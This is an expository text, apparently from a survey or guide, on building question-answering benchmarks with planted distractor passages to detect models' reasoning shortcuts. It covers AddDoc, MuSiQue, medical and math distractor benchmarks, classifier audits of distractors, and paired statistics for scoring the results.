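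Planted answers need variety too. Wang and Bansal trained a model with distractor sentences that were placed randomly but used AddSent's fixed planted answers. The model scored 77.37 when the test distractors used those same answers and 73.65 when they used new ones. When Wang and Bansal also varied the planted answers in training, the two scores were nearly equal, at 77.45 and 77.06.

### What a gain from training can show

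Jiang and Bansal trained their networks on HotpotQA plus 40% of a set of AddDoc examples, placing the altered copies at random positions. They drew the new titles and random planted answers from the training set, so that a model could not memorize those used in the test. They scored the models by exact match.

| Model | Edited questions, before → after training on AddDoc | Original questions, before → after |
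|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 26.67 → 37.65 | 42.32 → 41.55 |
| One-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 34.00 → 44.65 | 43.12 → 45.12 |
| Two-hop | 34.71 → 40.72 | 47.68 → 45.71 |
| Two-hop, supporting-fact supervision | 32.30 → 46.87 | 46.41 → 47.08 |

For the two models with supporting-fact supervision, the gap between scores on original and edited questions almost disappeared. These models may have learned to join the facts or to recognize AddDoc's copies. Good scores on the original questions don't show which, because those questions contain no altered copies, so learning to avoid the copies wouldn't lower a model's scores on them.

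Two further tests make it less likely that a simple cue gave the altered copies away. When Jiang and Bansal moved the copies to the beginning of the context, no model's score changed by more than about 0.3 points, so position was not a cue, unlike with AddSent. When they doubled the copies to eight, the models without supporting-fact supervision lost about 3.5 points, while those with it lost 1.2 and 2.6. This suggests learning to mark evidence helped the models distinguish the real document from the copies.

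But both tests still used AddDoc's copies. After training, the plain one-hop model answered some questions correctly in their original form but wrongly after editing. In 95.4% of these cases, its wrong answer still included text from an altered copy. Testing the trained models on false chains written by GPT-4 would be more informative, because those chains have different giveaways.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, offer a general way to interpret such gains. They take a trained model, train it further on a few examples from the harder test, and score it on both versions:

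- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The original training data probably lacked variety.
- **Neither score changes.** The harder test exposes a weakness that this kind of model can't easily overcome.
- **The original score falls.** The two datasets differ systematically, perhaps because one contains a cue that the other lacks.

After 400 AddSent examples, BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap but had lost 7% on the original questions. Liu and colleagues also attribute this loss to the position of the added sentence. If every training paragraph ends with a fake sentence, ignoring the last sentence works in training but fails on ordinary paragraphs that end with the answer. A drop on the original questions can reveal that a model has learned this cue, but the drop isn't always large. Jia and Liang's retrained model learned the same cue and lost only 0.7 points, probably because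 its training data included original examples.

Fast learning is another warning sign. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model must decide whether a sentence with numbers follows from another sentence. A model closed the whole performance gap after training on 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. They then found that three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the test right. For example, about a third of the items contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label.

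### Recent training results

Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on about 10,000 examples, 2,589 of which paired a supporting passage with an altered version. The model's *factuality score*, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, rose from an average of 78.4 to 83.8 across twelve benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't use the researchers' distractors, so the gain can't come from recognizing how the altered passages were written.

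Distractor training accounts for only part of the improvement. The rest of the training taught the model to plan its reasoning. On CRAG, a benchmark of questions with web pages, the full method scored 39.2, compared with 37.0 for the version without distractor training and 34.2 for the untrained model. Kachuee and colleagues warn that synthetic distractors may not capture the variety of real ones.

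On HotpotQA, the score fell from 93 to 89 out of 100 questions. The number of false answers did not change, but the number of answers the judging system could not verify rose from one to five. This small drop is not good evidence that the training harmed multi-hop reasoning, and there is no evidence of improvement.

Yandex reports a larger effect in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. After training on long documents with questions about them, the model relied too heavily on the documents it was given. Yandex asked it factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. The model's score fell by 30% to 40% in relative terms when the documents were present. After further training on examples with irrelevant documents, it fell by 10%.

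This shows that the model learned to fall back on its memory when the documents didn't help, which is a useful skill for a search assistant. It doesn't show that the model can choose between two candidate answers and reject a planted one, because the documents contained no answer to the question. The test also compares a question with documents to one without, so the length of the input changes along with its content.

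Training on distractors doesn't always help, even when they are made the same way as the test distractors. Lee and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate solved examples made this way, and its average score with misleading passages fell from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute such losses to the model forgetting earlier skills. When they instead rewarded correct answers, the average rose to 31.5, and it rose to 33.4 when they also rewarded the use of relevant evidence. On MuSiQue, however, adding the evidence reward lowered the score from 22.4 to 20.5.

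### Auditing the distractors with a classifier

Instead of training a question-answering model, a builder can look for giveaways by training a simple classifier to tell added passages from original ones without seeing the question. If the classifier saw the question, it could succeed by reasoning correctly, which would not be a flaw in the benchmark.

1. **Collect the passages.** Take the added passages and the supporting documents they compete with, since a model that follows the shortcut has to choose between these.
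2. **Describe each passage.** Record surface features such as its length, sentence length, rare words and punctuation. Add features of its place in the context, such as its position and whether its title appears elsewhere. A classifier that reads each passage in isolation would miss AddDoc's title cue.
3. **Split the data by item.** Train on some items and test on others, with all the passages from one item on the same side.
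4. **Measure the result.** The *AUROC* is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen original passage as more likely to be original than a randomly chosen added one. Guessing gives 0.5.
5. **Repair and repeat.** Find the features that the classifier relied on, change the distractors and run the audit again.

The AUROC also gives a rough idea of how much a giveaway could undermine the distractor. If the AUROC is 0.9, a model that uses the same giveaway to choose between two candidates that fit the cue will be right about 90% of the time instead of 50%, so the distractor has hardly weakened the shortcut.

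Small differences from 0.5 can be chance. For m original and n added passages, the standard error of a guessing classifier is roughly

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

With 500 of each, this is 0.018, so values between about 0.46 and 0.54 are compatible with guessing. A builder should also measure how well the classifier tells the supporting documents from the original distractors, because some difference may have existed before the edit. The edit should at least not increase it.

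Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, ran a similar audit on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of multiple-choice training questions. In each question, the correct option comes from a real text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier with five surface features reached an AUROC of 0.562 on 315,499 options, with 0.584 for mathematics but only 0.416 for code. Xin read ten code questions and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" replaced by ">".

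An AUROC well below 0.5 on so many options is unlikely to be chance. One possible cause is that near-identical options ended up on opposite sides of the train-test split. A classifier that memorizes the wrong version in training will then reject the correct version in testing. A simpler classifier, less able to memorize, scored 0.503 on the same code. AddDoc's copies are also near-identical to the real documents, so an audit of AddDoc needs to split the data by item.

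Finding a giveaway doesn't prove that models use it. Xin tested this by training two copies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, one on the original questions and one on a version in which a language model had reworded all the options. Code options got only new variable names and formatting, because a full rewrite might have corrected the deliberate errors. Xin then took test questions with reworded options and put one wrong option back into its original wording. If the first model had learned to use the style of the options, this change should have lowered its score more than the second model's. Instead, the first model lost 2.1 points and the second lost 2.7.

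The result is weak evidence that such cues are harmless. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and the models scored 21.2% and 23.3% on the reworded questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. They may have learned too little of the task to pick up its shortcuts.

A builder could adapt this test by having one language model reword both the supporting documents and the distractors. The baseline then has to be the reworded originals, because rewording alone can lower scores. Rewording also requires another validity check, since a paraphrase could drop the detail that makes the planted answer wrong. If the audit finds only a difference in length or position, correcting that directly is simpler.

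## Which kinds of benchmark can be edited

Most of the examples so far resemble the item about Kasper Schmeichel's father, which has ten documents, a short answer and a record of which documents support it. Many benchmarks lack at least one of these features. For the edit to work, an item needs five things:

- **A supplied context.** The builder has to control what the model reads, or there is nowhere to put the distractor.
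- **A short, checkable answer.** The scorer has to tell the gold answer from the planted one.
- **Known supporting evidence.** The builder has to know which text leads to the gold answer, both to imitate it and to avoid contradicting it.
- **A condition that the shortcut skips.** The distractor has to fit the cue but fail some other part of the question, as R. Kelly Schmeichel fails "father of Kasper".
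- **An answer that doesn't depend on the whole context.** Adding a document about someone else must leave the answer unchanged.

| Kind of benchmark | Supplied context | Short answer | Known evidence | Skipped condition | Unchanged by added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop bridge questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-hop comparison questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multiple-choice reading | Yes | Yes | Rarely marked | Usually | Usually |
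| Medical exam questions | Yes | Yes | Rarely marked | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics word problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions about long contexts | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Closed-book questions | No | Yes | No | – | – |
| Counting over all documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Summaries and other open-ended tasks | Usually | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
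| Agents searching a live collection | No | Usually | Partly | Usually | Usually |

### Bridge, comparison and other multi-hop questions

Bridge questions suit the edit best because the shortcut lets a reader skip the bridge entity. Comparison questions have no bridge entity, since the question names both things to look up, as in whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. A reader can dismiss a distractor about a third band by its name, and a distractor that placed Iron Maiden in another country would contradict the evidence.

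A shortcut for a comparison question would need a single passage that makes the comparison itself, such as "Leo is one-year older than Kate". Wikipedia articles rarely contain such passages, so Jiang and Bansal left these questions, about a fifth of the development set, unedited. Their overall results therefore understate the effect of the edits. If the one-hop model did equally well on the comparison questions in both tests, its overall loss of 15.65 points corresponds to about 20 points on the edited questions.

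Comparison questions usually allow only two answers, so a guess is right about half the time no matter how many documents are added.

Other multi-hop questions give a builder more ways to add distractors. Mavi and colleagues list *intersection* questions, such as who is the only person to have won both an Olympic medal and a Nobel prize (Philip John Noel-Baker). A builder can add one document about another Olympic medallist and one about another Nobel laureate. Each condition alone then fits two people in the context, but only Noel-Baker meets both.

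2WikiMultiHopQA also has *inference* questions. *ConRAG* (2026) explains that a single term in these questions covers two steps, so "paternal grandfather" means the father of someone's father, and the question doesn't mention the father in between. Documents about the same person's mother and her father would be natural distractors, because they lead to a second grandfather whom only the word "paternal" rules out.

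### MuSiQue builds the distractors in

Instead of repairing finished items, Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to resist shortcuts from the start. They explain the aim with a simple calculation. Suppose a model answers each step of a question correctly with probability p. If the steps are independent, it completes all k steps with probability pᵏ. A model that skips to the last step succeeds with probability r, however long the chain is. The shortcut therefore pays off unless

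r < pᵏ

With p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.81 for two steps and 0.66 for four, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is less accurate than proper reasoning on the two-step question but more accurate on the four-step one. Longer chains therefore need stronger distractors.

Trivedi and colleagues build each question by joining single-step questions from five existing datasets. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

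They test the second question with the linking name hidden, and they drop the first if trained models can answer it without its paragraph. Crowd workers then check the link and write the combined question. The resulting dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four steps, each with 20 paragraphs.

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with two older benchmarks, using training sets of equal size. The table shows answer F1. The last row is the score on the deletion probe.

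| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The choice of questions lowered the one-paragraph model's score more than the choice of distractors did. Without the test for skipped steps, the model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. When the distractors came from all of Wikipedia instead of from paragraphs that support other questions, it scored 41.7.

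The source of the distractors mattered more for another shortcut, which is identifying the supporting paragraphs without being given the question. A model did this with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but scored 0.0 with MuSiQue's own distractors.

MuSiQue also has a version that pairs each question with an *unanswerable twin*, which asks the same question but has a context that lacks the answer to one randomly chosen step. A model earns credit for a pair only if it correctly judges which context is sufficient, and its score is then its ordinary F1 on the answerable one. A model that skips the first step will often fail to notice when that step is missing. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best multi-hop model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

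The twins are not perfectly reliable, since one of the researchers disagreed with the label on 5 of 50 sampled contexts. But they complement a distractor well, because they test whether a model detects that the context no longer determines an answer, while a distractor tests whether it picks the right one of two.

MuSiQue remains harder than the older benchmarks for small models. In *LongZero* (2026), two small Qwen3 models scored about 67 on HotpotQA and 77 to 78 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 47 to 51 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue is also convenient to edit further, because each question comes with its sub-questions, intermediate answers and one supporting paragraph per step. A builder doesn't have to guess the bridge entity from the titles, as AddDoc does.

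### HotpotQA in long-context leaderboards

HotpotQA is still in use despite its shortcuts. In September 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models opened a leaderboard for models that accept very long inputs. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* describes its five tasks, one of which uses HotpotQA questions. The context for each question combines the supporting passages with others sampled from the dataset, up to about 128,000 words. A reply counts as correct if it matches the answer text.

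The extra passages make the evidence harder to find but may leave the shortcut intact. A passage sampled from an unrelated question will rarely report an IFFHS vote in 1992. If the Schmeichel item were padded this way, a model that searches for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" would probably still find only one answer. A high score on this task shows that a model can locate relevant text in a long input, which is what the leaderboard is meant to measure, but it is weaker evidence that the model joined two facts.

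*PARSER* (2026) uses a similar test with 128 HotpotQA questions, asking each one at eight context lengths from 50 to 6,400 paragraphs (roughly 7,000 to 896,000 tokens). Because the questions are the same at every length, a builder could add one altered document to each version and compare each edited version with the unedited version of the same length. This would show whether the shortcut matters more as the evidence becomes harder to find.

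### Multiple-choice reading

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the exam's authors have already written plausible wrong answers, so the builder doesn't need to invent one. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, adapted AddSent to RACE, a set of English reading exams, on this principle:

1. Replace the nouns and numbers in the question with their nearest neighbours in the GloVe table.
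2. Replace one adjective, adverb or verb with its antonym.
3. If neither step changes anything, add "not" to the question.
4. Join the altered question to one of the three wrong options, chosen at random.
5. Insert the result at a random place in the passage.
6. Repeat with other replacement words and a different wrong option.

In one passage, Everett tries to persuade Mr. Hanson, a town councillor, to fund a skateboard park. The program inserts "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children", which reuses one of the question's wrong options. A planted answer taken from the options always has the right form, but one taken from AddSent's fixed list might not.

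The table shows the percentage of questions that four language models of the time answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Original RACE | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 25.5 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 62.3 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 69.2 |

Professional annotators answered 50 edited questions, with the option of calling any unanswerable. They accepted 98.0% as valid and answered 89.8% correctly, apparently 44 of the 49 valid ones. They made no mistakes on a different sample of 50 original questions. Si and colleagues attribute the errors to lapses unrelated to the edits, such as misreading the original text. But if the edits had no effect, all five errors would fall among the edited questions only about 3% of the time. The added sentences probably confused people a little too, though far less than they confused the models.

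The third step, which applies to 28.9% of the questions, is a weak point. A sentence such as "Everett was not trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to beautify the neighbourhood" misleads a reader who only matches words, but a careful reader can use it to rule out that option. With two such sentences, only two options remain.

Reusing the options can also create a new cue. The correct answers in RACE don't appear word for word in the passages, whereas the inserted sentences repeat wrong options exactly. A model trained on edited items could learn to reject any option it finds verbatim in the text. Si and colleagues trained models on edited examples and concluded that the gains came largely from artifacts of this general kind. Paraphrasing the wrong option before inserting it would reduce the risk.

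In a multiple-choice benchmark, a builder can also leave the passage unchanged and replace the wrong options. Si and colleagues used a model to extract phrases from the passage that looked like answers, and made these the new wrong options. Scores fell by an average of 44.5% in relative terms, compared with 35.1% for the added sentences. But some of the new options are fragments, such as "provide", so a careful reader may be able to rule them out by their form.

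### Medical examinations

A medical exam question usually describes a patient as context and asks for the best of four options. Because the relevant findings must belong to that patient, a remark about somebody else can mention a term linked to a wrong option without changing the answer. For example, MEDQA-TD includes a sentence about an aunt's parrot with "teardrop-shaped" feathers.

To choose among the candidate sentences for a question, Hong and colleagues calculated how strongly GPT-OSS-120B preferred a wrong option o to the gold option g when sentence c was added:

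log P(o | c) − log P(g | c)

They kept the sentence with the highest value and put it at the end of the patient's description, just before the question. They chose this model partly because it answers 91.4% of the unedited questions correctly when it reasons step by step, so its errors on edited questions usually come from the added sentence rather than gaps in its medical knowledge.

The table compares accuracy on the original questions, on MedDistractQA (an earlier benchmark with the same two types of distractor) and on MEDQA-TD.

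| Model | Original | MedDistractQA | MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 51.5 | 39.4 | 29.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.4 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0 | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-27B, medical | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, medical, reasons first | 74.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |
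| Qwen3-8B, reasons first | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-8B's loss on MEDQA-TD from 29.7 to 20.5 points. In one printed example, Llama-3.1-8B labeled the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning but then used it as a clue. All nine models are open and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

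Two further results suggest that the models followed the content of the added sentences. Adding a distractor made the models 2.4 to 3.6 times as likely to choose the option it pointed to. Hong and colleagues also tested four models with added sentences that pointed to the *correct* option. Average accuracy was about 65% with no added sentence, 40.8% with the distractors, and 78.5% with the sentences pointing to the correct option. Extra length alone would not lower accuracy in one case and raise it in the other. Adding sentences that point to the correct option is an easy control to use in any multiple-choice benchmark.

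Hong and colleagues did not first check the original questions for shortcuts. Their results therefore show that a stray medical term can bias a model towards an option, but not how many of the original correct answers depended on this effect. To measure that, a benchmark builder would have to find the misleading cues in the unedited questions, using the deletion tests described earlier.

### Mathematics word problems

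A solver that combines every number in a word problem will go wrong when one of them is irrelevant, such as the five small kiwis in GSM-NoOp. An earlier benchmark, GSM-IC (Shi et al., 2023), adds one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025) reports that this lowered accuracy noticeably, but criticizes GSM-IC for using only short chains of reasoning and for offering little control over how the added sentence relates to the rest of the problem.

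The GSM-DC benchmark makes explicit which quantities in a problem depend on which others. A program builds a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. The program picks out the path that leads to the answer, then adds distractors. A distractor may depend on quantities on the path, but none of those quantities may depend on a distractor.

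In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. There are two distractors:

- The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets. This number stands alone.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus is the sum of the other three quantities. A solver needs the answer to work it out, so it can't affect the answer.

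The calculation is 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 × 4 = 16. GSM-DC keeps numbers small by using remainders after division by five, so the gold answer is 1. A program can confirm that the equations on the path are unchanged, which is stronger evidence of validity than having people read a sample. This check does not cover the wording, but the sentences come from fixed templates that leave little room for ambiguity.

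Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six models on 100 problems per condition. They measured *step accuracy*, which counts a solution only if every equation in it is correct and uses quantities that the model has already defined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy stayed higher, though with only five possible remainders, a wrong calculation has about a one-in-five chance of giving the right answer.

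These figures don't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length, because fifteen extra facts also make a problem much longer. They also don't include a score with no distractors, and both models already failed most five-step problems with just one distractor.

Yang, Huang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value is inconsistent with the step accuracies above. It implies that going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, but the rate rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. Distractors may still do more harm in longer problems, but the exponent is not reliable enough to use for predictions.

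A later project, *DAGGER* (2026), adds distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla. Its models first write a graph of the problem and label each quantity as relevant or not, and a program then calculates the answer from the relevant ones. The labels show whether a model recognized the distractor, which a wrong answer alone does not reveal.

### Long contexts

Long-context benchmarks usually hide a few relevant sentences in a lot of other text, so they have plenty of room for distractors. However, *MUDDLE* shows that adding whole documents on the same topic may have little effect. Two benchmarks deal with shortcuts more directly, one by adding competing facts and the other by removing the matching words.

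Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *LV-Eval*, took questions from existing English and Chinese datasets and gave each one five contexts, from 16,000 to 256,000 words. They built the contexts in three stages:

1. **Mix in other documents.** The supporting documents are shuffled among documents from unrelated questions until the context reaches the required length.
2. **Insert confusing facts.** GPT-4 reads the question and answer and writes two statements that resemble the original fact. People correct any that contradict it, and the statements go between two sentences at a random place.
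3. **Replace names and phrases.** People choose substitutes for key words and apply them throughout the question, answer and context, so that a model can't answer from memory.

One of GPT-4's statements, "Albert Einstein was an Italian astronomer", contradicted the original fact, so an annotator changed the name to "Albert Beverley". This restores validity the same way AddDoc's new titles do. But if the question names Einstein, a reader can now reject the distractor by its surname alone, as with AddSent.

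Only six of LV-Eval's eleven datasets contain confusing facts, so its overall score mixes edited and unedited material. The most useful dataset for testing shortcuts is "hotpotwikiqa-mixup", which has 124 multi-hop questions, confusing facts and 232 replacement rules. Yuan and colleagues report that confusing facts can lower scores considerably, especially when a model must find a single fact in a long text. The 15 models they tested are now old, but *REFACT* (2026) still uses LV-Eval to evaluate models, at lengths of 16,000 to 128,000.

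Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, took the other approach and wrote questions that share almost no words with the evidence, so a model can't find the evidence by matching words. In one example, the context states that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short contexts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

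Small models still do poorly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them, along with results on a question-answering task from RULER, the benchmark that HELM's HotpotQA task comes from.

| Model | NoLiMa, 4K tokens | NoLiMa, 32K | RULER task, 4K | RULER task, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 17.2 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
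| Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 4.0 | 85.2 | 75.4 |

The gap fits the idea that models find evidence much more easily when it repeats the question's words, though the tasks differ in other ways, since NoLiMa also requires knowledge about places. The paper's own method, which changes how a model tracks the positions of words, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1.

Removing the matching words does not remove every shortcut. If only one character in the text lives near a landmark, a model can name that character without knowing where the landmark is. Adding a distractor, such as a sentence about another character who lives next to the Sydney Opera House, would fix this. That character might also have visited Dresden, but nothing in the context suggests it, so the gold answer stays valid.

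*UNREAL* (2026) provides some evidence that competing text matters on NoLiMa. With the supporting passage always present, passages retrieved for their similarity to the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the difference grew with the number of passages.

### Where the edit does not work

**Closed-book questions** test what a model remembers, so there is no context to edit. Adding one document that supports the answer and another that competes with it would turn the item into a reading test. Medical exams are a borderline case because a model needs its own knowledge of medicine to answer them, but the text includes the patient's details, which MEDQA-TD edits.

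The answer to a **counting question** depends on every document in the context. If a question asks how many of the documents describe a goalkeeper, adding another document about a goalkeeper changes the gold answer. A builder can still add documents that clearly fail the condition, such as one about a defender.

The position of a distractor can also matter. In another task on the HELM leaderboard, a model is given a long conversation with several identical requests and must repeat, for example, the second poem about tapirs. Adding a tapir poem after the second one leaves the gold answer unchanged, but adding one before it changes which poem is second. For such tasks, a program should recompute the answer after every edit and reject any edit that changes it.

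**Summarization** benchmarks are even harder to edit, because almost any added passage could belong in the summary. The HELM leaderboard includes summaries of whole novels, which it scores with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. If a builder added a chapter about a new character, a good summary might well mention that character, but the reference summary would not.

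Other **open-ended questions**, such as requests for advice or explanations, have no single gold answer for a distractor to compete with. The usual workaround is to ask a narrower question about the same documents. For example, a builder can replace a request to summarize a company's report with a question about which year its revenue first fell, then add a report from another company whose revenue first fell in a different year. The new question tests whether a model can find one fact that a good summary would need, but it doesn't test the ability to summarize.

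When **agents search a live collection**, such as the web, the builder doesn't control what they find, even if the questions are ideal. A distractor page about R. Kelly Schmeichel would have to be published on the web, where it could mislead people outside the test. The agent might never open it, and other pages could change between runs.

Mavi and colleagues describe the standard way to simplify such a task. Answering from an open collection consists of a search g, which selects documents, and a reading step h, which answers from them:

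f(q, C) = h(q, g(q, C))

When a benchmark includes a search step, its builder can run the search once, save the results and edit them like any other context. This restores control over what the model reads and makes the test repeatable, but the test then covers only reading and no longer search. Jiang and Bansal made the same choice when they used HotpotQA's ten supplied documents instead of the version that requires searching Wikipedia.

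To test the search as well, the builder can give the agent a search tool over a fixed copy of the collection and add the distractor to that copy. The validity check then has to cover the search results. If the distractor pushes a supporting document off the first page of results, the agent may fail because it never saw the evidence. The builder should record which documents the agent opened in each run and separate the runs in which it found all the evidence from the rest.

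*LOCA-bench* (2026) takes this control further by building the agent's whole environment. It varies the length of the environment's description from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the tasks comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.0% at the shortest length and 14.7% at the longest. The longest description exceeds the 200,000 tokens the model can read at once. The benchmark does not plant rival answers, but the builder of such an environment could add a single competing record, such as a second customer with the same surname, and know exactly what else the agent could find.

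## Scoring the edited benchmark and reading the result

A model's *adversarial accuracy* is its average score on the edited items, which Jia and Liang wrote as Adv(f). It is hard to interpret without the score on the original items, because a model that gets 60% of the edited items right may have lost 30 points to the distractors or none.

The comparison should be paired, meaning that the builder runs the same model on each item before and after the edit and counts how the answers change. Suppose a benchmark with 500 edited items gives these counts.

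| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 325 | 75 |
| Wrong before the edit | 15 | 85 |

The score fell 12 points, from 80% to 68%. 75 answers changed from right to wrong (losses), and 15 changed from wrong to right (gains). A distractor has no obvious way to correct a wrong answer, so the gains are probably chance variation. Chance should produce about as many losses as gains, so perhaps 15 of the 75 losses are also unrelated to the distractor.

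Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With b losses and c gains among n items, the standard error of the fall is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

which is 1.8 points here. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of items would give 2.7 points. The 95% interval is therefore 12 ± 3.6 points with pairing and 12 ± 5.4 without it.

Jiang and Bansal examined the items in both the top right cell, which they call "model-failures", and the top left, which they call "model-successes". The failures show where the wrong answers come from, and examining the successes revealed the question about Jennifer Kent's first film, which no distractor can fix.

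### A reader that uses only the shortcut

A drop in accuracy is easier to judge when compared with the drop expected from a reader that relies only on the shortcut. This reader is always right on the original item, because only one answer fits the cue. If the builder adds k distractors that fit the cue equally well, the reader must guess among k + 1 candidates and is right with probability 1/(k + 1).

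| Distractors added | Shortcut-only accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 67 |
| 4 | 20% | 80 |
| 8 | 11% | 89 |

A real model may use the shortcut on some items and reason on others. If it owes its correct answer to the shortcut alone on a share u of the items, the expected fall is u × k/(k + 1). Turned round, this gives

u = fall × (k + 1)/k

A 10-point drop suggests that the model relied on the shortcut for 20% of the items if each item has one distractor, but only 12.5% if each has four. Raw drops are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of distractors.

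The formula assumes that the reader has no preference among the candidates, which is easy to violate. Its one-in-five figure for four distractors is therefore a reference point for a fair set of distractors. A reader that takes the first match is right one time in five if the order is random, but always right if the evidence comes first and never right if it comes last. A reader that counts matching words will always choose a distractor that repeats more of the question than the evidence does, as AddSent's sentences often do. If three of the four distractors are obvious nonsense, the reader has only two plausible candidates.

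### Correcting for items that did not change

Many edited benchmarks contain items that the builder left alone. These dilute the fall. If e is the share of edited items, then

overall fall = e × (fall on edited items) + (1 − e) × (fall on unedited items)

AddDoc leaves comparison questions unedited, so e is about 0.79. Jiang and Bansal's one-hop network always gives the same output for the same input, so the second term is zero and its score on the edited questions falls by 15.65/0.79, or about 19.8 points. The correction is only approximate for a language model that samples its replies, because its score on the unedited items will vary slightly between runs. Scoring the edited items separately avoids this problem.

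A second source of dilution, edited items that never had a shortcut, is harder to remove. If the whole loss came from the roughly half of bridge questions that had one, the score on those questions would have fallen by 19.8/0.52, or about 38 points. Guessing among five candidates could account for most of that drop.

### Where the wrong answers come from

This arithmetic shows only that the shortcut could explain a drop in score. The wrong answers are better evidence. When AddDoc changed a correct answer from Jiang and Bansal's one-hop network to a wrong one, the new answer included text from an altered copy 96.3% of the time.

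That percentage also needs a baseline. A typical item's context held two supporting documents, four altered copies and four companion documents added to hide the copies' new titles. A model that chose its wrong answers at random from the nine documents other than the right one would choose from a copy 4/9 of the time, or 44%. The actual figure is more than twice that. It still does not show which cue the model used, since the copies resemble the true document in every respect and a model might prefer them for several reasons.

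The share also doesn't measure how often the model fails. After training on AddDoc, the edit lowered the same network's score by 3.9 points instead of 15.65, yet 95.4% of its remaining failures included text from a copy. A builder should report planted answers both as a share of all items and as a share of failures.

Three details of the counting can change the result:

- **Long answers.** Some of the network's answers ran across several documents, and a long stretch of text touches an altered copy more easily than a short one. Counting only replies that match the planted answer is stricter.
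- **Multiple choice.** A model may have favoured the planted option before the edit. The right comparison is how often it chose that option with no distractor in the context.
- **Negated evidence.** A passage can deny the truth while naming the gold answer, such as "Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world". Won and colleagues point out that a model may still give the correct name after reading such a passage. The scorer then can't tell whether the passage misled it, so a planted answer should always differ from the gold one.

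### A control of equal length

The other way to tie a fall to the shortcut is to test a third version of each item, with a control document in place of the distractor. The control has the same length, subject and style, but no answer that fits the cue. For the Schmeichel item, the builder could keep the document on R. Kelly Schmeichel and replace the sentence about his award with an equally long one about the clubs he played for. The fall then splits into two parts:

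original − edited = (original − control) + (control − edited)

The first part measures the effect of any extra or replaced text, and the second the effect of the false lead.

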